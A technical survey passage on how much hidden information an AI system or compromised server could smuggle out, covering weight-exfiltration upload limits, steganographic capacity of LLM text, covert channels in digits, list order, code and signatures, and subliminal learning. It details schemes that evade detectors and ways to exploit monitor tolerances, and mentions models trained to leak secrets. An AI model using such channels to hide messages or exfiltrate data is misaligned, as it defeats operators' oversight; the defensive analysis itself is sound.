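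Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues for protecting weights this way because they are enormous, whereas most other things worth stealing, such as emails or source code, are small compared with a company's normal traffic. The post estimates that all the data a laboratory's best model sends out over its lifetime will probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. Using a weaker model to compress the replies could narrow that gap. The weaker model, whose theft the laboratory could tolerate, runs both inside and outside the protected area and predicts what the strong model will write, so only corrections to its predictions need to cross the boundary.

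The post's author gave such limits about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence. He hoped for hundredfold compression, or about 0.1 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues have since compressed real chatbot conversations about elevenfold without changing a word, using small models adapted to each topic. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answers more briefly gave about thirtyfold compression on competition mathematics problems.

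They also tried replacing the strong model's text with yes-or-no answers. A small model drafted an answer and asked the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and only the replies crossed the boundary. On problems that the small model got wrong and the strong model got right, this fixed between 7% and 72% of the answers, depending on the test. Much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On a set of school mathematics problems, it fixed 23% with the strong model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. The strong model was also given the correct answer, which it would not have in real use. Still, the experiment suggests a layered design in which stronger models get tighter caps and the strongest may answer only yes or no.

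At least one laboratory says it uses caps. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls", or limits on the rate of outgoing data, among the measures that protect its model weights. Anthropic introduced these protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to withstand the world's most capable state attackers, calls for hardware that physically limits the flow of data out of the area where the weights are kept. Its guidance assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it requires other controls where this is not so.

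### Compressing the secret

A thief can compress too. The size that matters for a cap is therefore the smallest version of the secret that is still worth stealing. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days needed to smuggle out a model as

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

where $M$ is the size of the model in bits, $c$ is the fraction left after compression, $E$ is the number of bits each user receives per day, $N$ is the number of accounts the thief controls, and $s$ is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and a thief with up to 200,000 accounts who can use up to a tenth of the output. They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At the top of those ranges, the formula gives:

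| What each user receives per day | Without compression | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% chance of success | 188 days, 83% chance |
| Ten pages and one image | 118 days, 89% chance | 3.7 days, 99.6% chance |

Compression makes theft through text likely to succeed when it would otherwise be nearly hopeless, and adding one image per day helps the thief even more. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they were calculated with the same daily chance of detection no matter how much the thief sends. Using a tenth of the output also means hiding nearly five bits in every word. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates that checking replies against a trusted copy of the model could increase the time needed to steal a terabyte from about one day to more than 200 days.

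The strongest evidence is for compressing a model about 16 times. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters by that much and then retrained it briefly, as a thief could after stealing it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. With compression of about 28 times, it fell to 48.4%. They suggest a much larger model might shrink 160 times, but they based this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test whether that model still worked. Even compressing 16 times reduces a one-terabyte model to about 63 gigabytes, so a cap that lets out 100 gigabytes before anyone reacts no longer protects it.

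A random key can't be compressed, but a sender can reduce a client's file to one diagnosis, compressing thousands of bits into one. Schroeder de Witt is concerned with who decides what to keep. Research secrets can be compressed in a similar way. RAND, a US research organization, notes that insights about how to build better models can leak through channels as narrow as a conversation.

No practical cap on total traffic can protect secrets this small. Even if the assistant's replies compressed to 0.1 bits per token, each would still be 50 bits long. Six replies could hold the whole key, and a cap low enough to protect the medical fact would stop the assistant from replying at all.

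## Bounding the hidden bits in generated text

To protect a key or a diagnosis, the operator needs an upper limit on $r$, the number of hidden bits per token. That limit depends on what the observer can check. An observer with only a list of approved outputs can reject anything not on the list, while one with a copy of the model can also check whether each output appears as often as the model would produce it.

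### Three limits on a single choice

Let $X$ be the secret and $Y$ the token that the sender chooses. Their mutual information can also be written from the output's side:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) \le H(Y)$$

The subtracted term is never negative, so the leak can't exceed the entropy of the output. A codebook or key agreed in advance doesn't raise this limit, because it contains no information about the secret. The operator therefore has to find the highest entropy the sender can give its outputs without the observer objecting.

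At temperature 1, the model gives the four tokens in the toy vocabulary from earlier probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. If the observer accepts any of the four, however often each appears, the sender can hide the most information by using them equally often, and the limit is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per token. For a set of $M$ acceptable outputs, the limit is $\log_2 M$ bits per output.

If the tokens must appear with the model's own frequencies, the entropy is fixed at 1.39 bits. The sender loses 0.61 bits because it has to use the first token far more often than it would if it could choose the frequencies.

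Real checks usually let small deviations through. A common measure of deviation is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, between the model's distribution $P$ and the sender's distribution $Q$:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Otherwise, it gives the average evidence, in bits, that an innocent token provides of having come from $P$ and not from $Q$. If the observer tolerates a departure of $\varepsilon$, the limit is the highest entropy of any distribution within that distance:

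$$\max \{\, H(Q) : D(P\|Q) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Solving this numerically for the four tokens gives the middle rows below. The last column assumes a reply made up of 500 such choices.

| What the observer accepts | One choice | 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own frequencies | 1.39 bits | 695 bits |
| A departure of 0.01 bits per token | 1.51 bits | 755 bits |
| A departure of 0.1 bits per token | 1.76 bits | 880 bits |
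| Any of the four tokens | 2 bits | 1,000 bits |

A tolerance of 0.01 bits adds about 0.12 hidden bits, twelve times the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.61 bits would impose no restriction, because using the four tokens equally often departs from the model by that amount.

### From one token to a whole reply

The entropy of a reply is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, each given the text before it. A 500-token reply can carry about 8,300 bits if the observer accepts any of 100,000 tokens at every position. If the reply must match the model's distribution, the limit depends on how varied the model's prose is, which several groups have measured.

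In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) had three models answer instructions at temperature 1, with every token in the vocabulary available. In *Shimmer*, Bai, Pang and colleagues (2025) allowed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. In *L²·M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 for humorous stories in the style of Shakespeare, at temperature 1.1 and top-p 0.95.

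| Model | Candidates | Entropy per token | 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | All | 0.62 bits | 308 bits |
| Mistral | All | 0.82 bits | 411 bits |
| Qwen2 | All | 1.56 bits | 780 bits |
| Llama 2 | Top-p 0.95 | 1.15 bits | 575 bits |
| Mistral | Top 100 | 1.60 bits | 800 bits |
| Llama 3 | Top 100 | 1.72 bits | 861 bits |
| Llama 2 | Top 100 | 2.42 bits | 1,210 bits |

Even at the lowest figure, one reply has room for the assistant's 256-bit key. The models measured are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the operator of a current commercial model would have to repeat the measurement.

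The two figures for Llama 3 differ almost threefold, and the higher one is for sampling with unlikely candidates removed. Removing them can never raise the entropy of a choice, so the difference must come from the prompts or some other detail of the set-up. An average over ordinary prompts is not a safe limit if the receiver can write the prompt, because a customer who asks for a list of random words will get much more entropy per token than one who asks about opening hours.

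Averages also hide a few positions where the choice of tokens is very wide. Gaure and colleagues excluded the 0.6% of positions at which more than 1,024 tokens remained possible, because they suspected a flaw in the model's training. Those positions averaged about 7.5 bits each. A 500-token reply would contain about three of them, enough for 22 hidden bits, and a sender would have no reason to exclude them.

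Tolerances need the same care, because relative entropies also add up over a reply. A departure of 0.1 bits per token comes to 50 bits over 500 tokens, which would be overwhelming evidence to an observer who could test the whole reply. It is safer to set a single tolerance, $\varepsilon$, for the whole reply. An observer who never flags an innocent reply may still miss a share $2^{-\varepsilon}$ of the altered ones, or 93% for a tolerance of 0.1 bits. A sender could exploit this by matching the model's frequencies in 93% of its replies and ignoring them in the rest. In the four-token example, that raises the average from 695 bits to about 715.

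An observer who keeps logs can set a tighter limit on the hidden bits. Gaure and colleagues note that telling apart two distributions a distance $d$ apart takes roughly $1/d^2$ samples, so a million tokens, or 2,000 replies, would be enough to notice differences of about a thousandth. As the log grows, a sender trying to avoid detection must keep closer to the model's distribution, and the limit on its hidden bits moves closer to the entropy of that distribution.

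### How temperature, top-k and top-p lower the limits

The operator can reduce the entropy directly by changing the sampling settings. The effect on the four-token choice is as follows:

| Setting | Tokens left | Limit if any remaining token is acceptable | Limit at the model's own frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 1.39 bits |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4 | 2 bits | 0.69 bits |
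| Top-p of 0.9 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Top-k of 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.80 bits |

Lowering the temperature leaves the list of candidate tokens unchanged, so it does not restrict a sender that ignores token frequencies. Top-k and top-p sampling shorten the list, which lowers both limits. If the list is cut to the 100 most likely tokens, a sender that ignores frequencies can hide at most 6.6 bits per token, compared with 16.6 for a full vocabulary of 100,000.

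The shorter list constrains a compromised server only if someone uses a clean copy of the model to check that each token was on the list. An observer who also knows the seed can set a much lower limit on the hidden bits.

Lower settings make the prose more predictable, so an operator will want to lower them only so far. At the settings that Gaure and colleagues used, about 40% of positions had only one possible token, yet the average was still 1.15 bits per token. Limiting a 500-token reply to one bit would require an average of 0.002 bits per token, about a three-hundredth of the lowest entropy in the table of models.

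These settings also restrict only the sampler. Even at temperature zero, a model that has learned to send messages could signal the medical fact by choosing whether to open with "Certainly" or "Of course". Against such a model, the relevant entropy is the reply's entropy to someone who doesn't know the secret. To match an innocent distribution, the observer would need probabilities from a trusted model that hasn't seen the secret either.

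### Two definitions of undetectable

Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the distributions of innocent messages and messages with hidden content. A system is $\varepsilon$-secure if this relative entropy is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Perfect security holds however much computing power the observer has.

The definition assumes that everyone knows the exact distribution of innocent messages. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) calls such assumptions unrealistic because nobody can say exactly how plausible every possible text is. The objection is strong if the sender is pretending to be a human writer. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) bounds the total distance from real writing by the sum of the model's own distance from real writing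 and the distance that the hidden message adds. For an AI assistant, the first distance is zero because its innocent replies come from the model itself.

In 2002, Nicholas Hopper and colleagues proposed a less demanding definition of security that considers only observers with realistic computing power. In the version that Pang and Bai use, the observer chooses messages to hide and receives either text that carries them or ordinary output from the model. The scheme is secure if no efficient method can tell which it is with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, meaning one that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the length of the shared key. Schemes that draw their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator can meet only this less demanding definition, because an observer with unlimited time could try every key.

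The weaker definition does not let the sender carry noticeably more. An observer with the model can compute each token's surprisal, $\log_2(1/p)$, which is high for unlikely tokens. In undetectable text, the average surprisal has to match the model's entropy almost exactly, or the observer could use the difference to detect it. And the entropy of the sender's outputs can never exceed their average surprisal:

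$$H(Q) \le \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

The operator can use this inequality however well the sender hides the message. If replies average 0.8 bits of surprisal per token over the long run, they can carry at most 0.8 hidden bits per token on average, whatever code the sender uses. As before, the probabilities must come from a model without access to the secret.

### The most that a perfectly hidden message can carry

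The entropy is an upper limit that a sender might not be able to reach. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much information a sender can hide with perfect security. They assume the sender first encrypts the message, so that every string of bits is equally likely. The sender then needs a rule for turning the encrypted bits into text.

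A coupling is a table of joint probabilities whose rows and columns add up to totals fixed in advance. Here is one for a single encrypted bit and the four tokens:

| Encrypted bit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 50% |
| Total | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 100% |

To send a 0, the sender always writes token 1. To send a 1, it picks one of the four tokens in the proportions shown in the second row. The column totals are the model's own probabilities, so an observer who doesn't know the bit sees nothing unusual. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a table of this kind.

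Many tables have the same totals. If both rows were identical, the token would reveal nothing about the bit. To compare them, write the mutual information as

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

The row totals fix $H(X)$ and the column totals fix $H(Y)$, so the table that carries the most information is the one with the lowest joint entropy, $H(X,Y)$, called the minimum entropy coupling. In this example it is the table above, which carries 0.52 bits. Tokens 2, 3 and 4 identify the bit with certainty, but token 1 leaves some doubt.

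That is well below the entropy of 1.39 bits because the message has only two possible values. With a long encrypted message, the message can determine nearly every choice, and the total number of hidden bits approaches the entropy. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) already described a perfectly secure method for sources with limited memory, in which the number of hidden bits approaches the entropy as the blocks of text grow longer. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* proved that a perfectly undetectable scheme can have a positive capacity, whereas the rates of earlier perfectly secure schemes fell to zero.

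Finding the best table is strongly NP-hard, according to *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025), so nobody expects a fast exact method for large cases. Fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest joint entropy. However, *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) points out that a scheme that builds a new table for every token can lose capacity each time. If a token has only 0.62 bits of entropy, a guarantee of losing no more than one bit still allows it to lose all its capacity.

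### How close working schemes come

Recent schemes hide nearly as many bits as the entropy allows, without solving the coupling problem exactly. Before reading the reply, the receiver can't rule out any message. A token with probability $p$ is consistent with about a share $p$ of the remaining candidates, so it conveys $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the average over all tokens is the entropy. Newer schemes carry forward the remainder that older ones wasted by trying to read whole bits from each token separately.

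Yan and Murawaki compared methods on GPT-2, an old model with an unusually high entropy of almost 6 bits per token. They used random 128-bit messages and 1,000 texts per method. The approximate coupling method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used 71% of the available entropy, SparSamp, a scheme from 2025, used 97%, and Yan and Murawaki's method used 99.98%. All three preserve the model's probabilities. For messages of 32 to 8,192 bits, Yan and Murawaki's method stayed between 99.2% and 100.4%. Figures can slightly exceed 100% because the limit applies to long-run averages, not to a particular sample of texts.

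Results on newer models, whose prose is less varied, are more useful to the operator. In 2025, Bai and colleagues used 70% to 78% of the entropy. In 2026, Pang and Bai tested SparSamp, which used 87% to 93%, and their own scheme, which used 98.4% on Mistral, 99.1% on Qwen2 and 99.2% on Llama 3. They also proved a lower bound on their scheme's capacity that is close to the entropy for long messages.

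Attempts at detection largely failed, as the theory predicts. Pang and Bai trained a classifier to recognise the altered texts, and it scored close to chance. Three people who judged Yan and Murawaki's texts were right 47% to 51% of the time.

An operator should therefore treat the entropy as a realistic estimate of how many hidden bits a compromised server could send. These schemes do need a receiver who has the shared key and the prompt and can reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. A model that has invented or learned its own code doesn't control the sampler as a compromised server does. The models that Meier and colleagues trained to leak secrets sent 32 bits per output, so the entropy still appears to be a loose limit for such models.

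### Trading hidden bits against disturbance

A receiver without an exact copy of the model can still read a cruder code. Silva, Sala and Gabrys (2024), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, studied how much such a code disturbs the model's output. At each step, their sender divides the vocabulary into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1, and raises the probability of the group that matches the bit it wants to send. No token's probability may rise to more than $\beta$ times its normal value. An error-correcting code corrects the errors that occur when a token from the wrong group is chosen anyway.

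In the four-token example, let token 1 stand for 0 and the other three for 1. With $\beta = 2$, sending a 0 always produces token 1, and sending a 1 produces one of the other tokens 73% of the time. This is the coupling in the table above, so the token carries 0.52 bits and the overall frequencies are unchanged. With $\beta = 2.1$, the token carries 0.56 bits, and the relative entropy is only 0.001 bits. At about $\beta = 2.75$, the sender can always produce a token from the intended group, so the token carries a full bit, and the relative entropy is 0.055 bits.

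Silva and colleagues found the same pattern with OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta. The receiver had a compressed copy of the model, whose probabilities differed slightly from the original's. At $\beta = 2$, the sender transmitted a quarter of a bit per token with a relative entropy of about zero. Raising $\beta$ to 2.1 doubled the rate to half a bit, with a relative entropy of 0.0006 per token. Transmitting three quarters of a bit required $\beta = 20$. A receiver without any copy of the model got nothing until $\beta$ reached 5, and only 0.4 bits at 15.

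The disturbance is a relative entropy of only 0.0006 per token, but their error-correcting code spreads each message over 64,800 tokens, or about 130 of the assistant's replies. Over that length, the relative entropy adds up to about 39, which an observer who knew the code would very likely notice. A shorter code would be harder to notice but would correct errors less efficiently. Either way, the sender at $\beta = 2$ doesn't need to risk detection, since a quarter of a bit per token delivers the key in about 1,000 tokens.

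An operator can also limit the hidden information by capping $\beta$. If no secret can make any token more than $\beta$ times as likely as it would be under the model, each token carries at most $\log_2 \beta$ hidden bits. This limit is one bit per token for $\beta = 2$ and 0.14 bits per token, or 69 bits per reply, for $\beta = 1.1$. The cap is hard to enforce because an observer sees which token the sender chose but not the probability with which the sender chose it.

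### A limit for a single text

Entropy describes a source that could have produced many texts. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, looks for a limit that applies to a single text. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while the results of a million coin flips almost always need a program of about a million bits.

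Suppose somebody rewrites a text $M_1$ into $M_2$, keeping the meaning but hiding a message $P$ in the wording. Shportko's theorem states that

$$K(M_2) \ge K(M_1) + K(P) - O(\log n)$$

where $n$ is the combined length of the two texts and the last term is a small allowance that grows with its logarithm. The idea is that $M_2$ contains both the original and the message. If those have nothing to do with each other, no program can print $M_2$ without containing the information in both.

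This reasoning works if the exact original can be recovered from the rewritten text. Shportko tries to derive that from a definition of shared meaning, but the derivation fails. Under the definition, a description of the meaning determines each text almost completely. The rewritten text reveals the hidden message, so the description would have to determine the message too, but a later step of the proof treats the description and the message as unrelated. The proof also assumes that if the description determines the text, the text determines the description, which does not follow.

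In practice, readers can rarely reconstruct the exact wording of an original from a rewritten text. Without that reconstruction, only a weaker bound holds: a text must be at least roughly as complex as the message hidden in it. This bound is compatible with perfect undetectability because ordinary prose is already complex enough to hold a message. When an assistant writes a fresh reply, there is also no original whose complexity the reply could exceed.

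No program can compute $K$ for every text. If one could, a short extension would let it search for the first text with a complexity above a million bits and print it. The extended program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a text that no program that short can print. A compressed file and its decompressor together print the original text, so their combined size is an upper limit on $K$. But no general method can rule out a shorter description, so compressing both versions does not reliably measure the increase.

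Shportko therefore tested perplexity as a substitute. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, so text that a model predicts well has low perplexity. The test used the Binoculars score, a measure designed to detect AI-written text. It compares a text's surprisal with the average surprisal one model assigns to another's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote 300 passages of one to six sentences so that each sentence suggested one of eight colours, encoding three bits per sentence. In one example, it encoded red by adding "bloodshed" to a sentence about finishing a project.

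The encoded passages had an average score of 1.65, which fell to 1.34 after a second round of paraphrasing meant to remove the message. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. But the score fell in only 63% of the pairs, against 50% expected by chance, so it would make a poor detector. Shportko also compared the encoded passages with paraphrases rather than the clean originals, and paraphrasing may lower the score whether or not a text hides anything. A decoder could still identify 55% of the colours after the paraphrasing. The experiment fits the prediction that hidden messages raise surprisal, but is weak evidence for the theorem. It also used a code that visibly distorts the prose, unlike the schemes that preserve a model's probabilities.

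### Why low perplexity does not clear a text

Norelli and Bronstein show that an observer can conclude little from a text's ordinary perplexity. Their method hides one meaningful text inside another with the same number of tokens. They used Llama 3 to compare the probabilities of texts made this way with those of 1,000 Reddit posts and comments, each cut to 85 tokens. They chose three of the posts, one of average probability, one unusually probable and one unusually improbable, and hid each in 100 different texts. All the resulting texts had probabilities within the range of the real posts, while strings of random words or characters fell outside it.

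The texts were less probable, on average, than the ones hidden inside them. This difference helps someone who has both texts tell which is the original, but the assistant's operator sees only the reply. A probability threshold strict enough to catch such texts would also flag many genuine posts.

Schemes that preserve the model's probabilities remove even that difference. Their texts have the same average surprisal as innocent ones, so no threshold on perplexity can separate the two. Surprisal measures how much room a text has for a message, whether or not it contains one. A 500-token reply with a perplexity of 1.5 is highly predictable, but it still has 292 bits of surprisal, more than enough for the key.

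## Counting the hidden bits in numbers, code and ordering

An operator can sometimes put an upper limit on the hidden bits without a model's probabilities, by counting the versions of an output that would serve the user equally well. A price, a list or a short program usually has several such versions. If there are $N$, the choice among them can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits.

*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) proves a general form of this rule. In its model, a detector divides all possible outputs into permitted and forbidden ones. If nothing distorts the output on its way to the receiver, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of permitted outputs. In one example, the detector rejects any string of 0s and 1s that has more 1s than 0s. For strings of 101 digits, it rejects exactly half of the possibilities, but this lowers the capacity by only one bit,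 from 101 to 100.

When choices are independent, the numbers of versions multiply and the bits add. If one choice restricts another, the sum is still an upper limit. A dishonest sender may also give slightly worse answers, so $N$ has to include any that the observer can't tell from the best ones.

### Surplus digits

A digit with ten equally good values carries $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Suppose a client asks how far away the clinic is, and the assistant answers "4.2173906 km" when "4.2 km" would do. The six extra digits can carry 19.9 bits, so thirteen such answers can hold the 256-bit key. The last digit alone could reveal the medical fact, with odd meaning yes and even meaning no.

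Programs often pass each other more digits than anyone will read. The standard 64-bit format for fractional numbers keeps 53 binary digits of precision, while accuracy to three significant figures needs only about ten. The other 43 are spare, so six such numbers in a request to the outside supplier could carry the key.

Surplus digits can carry hidden information only if the observer cannot work them out independently. For example, an observer can calculate the straight-line distance between two known points to any given precision and check each digit, but an estimated waiting time has no single correct value to check against.

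### The order of a list

A list of $n$ different items has $n!$ possible orders, where $n!$ is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. If the user doesn't care about the order, it can carry $\log_2 n!$ bits:

| Items | Possible orders | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 2.4 billion billion | 61.1 |

Twelve lists of ten items could carry the assistant's key, and so could a single list of 58.

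Sorting appointments by date removes most of this freedom. Three appointments at the same time can still appear in six orders, which can encode 2.6 bits. Sorting doesn't limit which appointments the assistant offers. If twenty appointments suit the client and the assistant offers ten, it can choose them in 184,756 ways, which can encode 17.5 bits.

### One function, counted by hand

Code offers many more choices, because programmers can rewrite it extensively without changing what it does. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) lists the changes researchers use most often, including renaming variables, reordering unrelated statements, substituting equivalent statements and deleting comments. The eleven changes it tested did not make code less natural by a statistical measure. *CLASP* (2025) encodes the bits of a watermark, a hidden mark of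 origin, in the choice of names, loops, arithmetic expressions and code organization.

Suppose the assistant writes this Python function to calculate a client's bill:

```python
def total(fee, tax_rate, discount):
    tax = fee * tax_rate
    saving = fee * discount
    return fee + tax - saving
```

Other programs call the function, so its own name and the names of its three inputs have to stay the same. A cautious count of what remains gives:

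| Free choice | Versions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two middle lines | 2 | 1 |
| Name for `tax`, from eight plausible ones | 8 | 3 |
| Name for `saving`, from eight others | 8 | 3 |
| Order of the factors in the two multiplications | 4 | 2 |
| `fee + tax` or `tax + fee` | 2 | 1 |
| Indent of two or four spaces | 2 | 1 |
| Blank line before `return`, or none | 2 | 1 |
| No comment, or one of three | 4 | 2 |
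| All choices together | 16,384 | 14 |

Nineteen functions like this could carry the key. The count leaves out `fee - saving + tax`. That version gives the same answer on paper, but a computer rounds after each step, so the last digit could differ.

The total of 14 bits is an upper limit only if the observer rejects every version that is not on the list. *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* (2023) calls the space of variable names "almost infinite". A name made of any eight lower-case letters can carry 37.6 bits, so seven such names are enough for the key. The names would look odd to a human reviewer, but the program would run normally. Python also ignores spaces at the end of a line, so ending each of the four lines with 0 to 15 spaces would add another 16 bits. An automatic formatter can remove spacing choices by imposing a canonical form, which is a single permitted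 layout.

### Why predictable code still has many versions

Measured entropies suggest that code has much less room for hidden information. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) recorded the probabilities that two open models assigned to each token while writing programs for graphics processors. In Nvidia's CUDA language, the average entropy per token was 0.058 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.101 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. If these figures are in natural logarithms, the usual default in machine-learning software, they equal about 0.08 and 0.15 bits. A 500-token program would then have about 42 bits of entropy for the first model and 73 for the second.

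The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models measured on prose had between 0.62 and 2.42 bits per token. Those were different models, but *WaterMod* (2025) found the same pattern within a single small model, which had lower entropy when solving programming and mathematics problems than when continuing news articles. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to score existing texts and found an average surprisal of 3.7 bits per token. An operator should not use that figure for an assistant's own replies, because text that a model did not write gives higher figures.

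Entropy can be low even when there are many equivalent versions, because it depends on how often the model uses each one. Suppose eight variable names would work equally well, but the model picks one of them 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other seven. The entropy of the choice is 0.11 bits, although a sender free to use all eight equally could hide three bits. Models do seem to strongly favour some versions over others. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-generated functions and found the AI-generated ones more templated and about half as long.

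A per-token average also spreads the information from a few free choices over many forced tokens. Once a program has introduced the name `tax`, it has to repeat that name later, and the language's syntax determines most of the punctuation. The function above is about 40 tokens long, so even its full 14 bits come to only 0.35 bits per token.

The usual way of measuring entropy may also miss some of it. In *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) point out that the calculation follows one text from start to finish. It leaves out the alternatives that could have followed a different beginning, so it tends to underestimate the entropy of whole texts. Averaging over many randomly drawn texts corrects this, but *WaterMod*'s experiments always took the most likely token. Le and colleagues also built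 a watermark that chooses among whole sentences. On translations, it scored 77 out of 100 for detection, compared with 46 for a token-by-token method. Translations therefore seem to leave more room for a hidden mark than a token-by-token method can use.

If the observer only runs the code to see whether it works, the limit on hidden bits depends on the number of equivalent versions of the code, not on the entropy. Twelve functions like the one above fit into a 500-token reply and could carry 168 bits, far more than the 42 or 73 bits calculated from the measured entropies.

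### Numbers that must look random

A digital signature is a pair of numbers showing that a document came from the holder of a private key. Making one often requires a fresh random number. In 1984, Simmons found that a signer could hide a message in that number, and he called this a subliminal channel. He later found such channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm, a US standard. There, the signature consists of

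$$r = (g^k \bmod p) \bmod q \qquad \text{and} \qquad s = k^{-1}(h + xr) \bmod q$$

where $p$, $q$ and $g$ are public, $h$ is computed from the document, $x$ is the private key and $k$ is the random number. The notation "mod" means the remainder after division. A receiver who knows $x$ can rearrange the second equation to recover $k$:

$$k = s^{-1}(h + xr) \bmod q$$

Almost any value of $k$ below $q$ gives a valid signature, so the counting rule applies. If $q$ is 256 bits long, one signature can carry at least 255 bits, nearly all of the assistant's key. An observer without the private key would have to break the signature scheme to recover $k$, and even then could not tell an encrypted message from a random value.

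The receiver has to hold the private key, which would also let him forge signatures. A slower method avoids this by having the signer try new values of $k$ until some agreed digits of the signature spell out part of the message. Each extra bit doubles the work, as it does for a server that discards replies until one suits its message. Cryptographers have designed protocols in which the signer must prove that it did not choose $k$ to suit a message. A signer can still leak one bit by deliberately failing the proof, much as Lampson's service could by refusing a job.

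In the assistant example, the likely sender is compromised software that signs booking confirmations, because language models rarely calculate signatures themselves. The same danger exists wherever software issues random-looking values. For example, a 128-bit session identifier can carry up to 128 hidden bits.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Unlike in Simmons's subliminal channels, nobody composes a message or agrees on a code.

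The experiment starts with a "teacher", a model that has been told, for example, that it loves owls. Researchers ask it to continue lists of numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers and ask it to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they train another student on numbers from a model that was not given the instructions.

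*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 answers per student and found the same effect. The effect also appeared with politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, while the comparison student named him in 0.06%. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

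Transfer generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's instructions shift its internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training on those numbers shifts the student in the same direction, but other models represent the same trait by a different direction. When Blank and colleagues shifted an OLMo model towards a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with that trait.

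Even with a shared base, the effect can depend on how the student is trained and prompted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, and disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights. In one test, a student's answers named wolves 50% of the time when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time when it had none. The original model's rate was 9%.

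More complex traits can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, they also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, so they received more information than the text contains. In another experiment, the teacher was good at counting letters. Training a student only on the text of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

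A content filter fails here because no single list of numbers looks suspicious. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's lists from the comparison lists, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Small differences in how often each number appears can still add up over thousands of lists. To test whether the distribution of numbers was enough for transfer, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with synthetic ones, which preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer.

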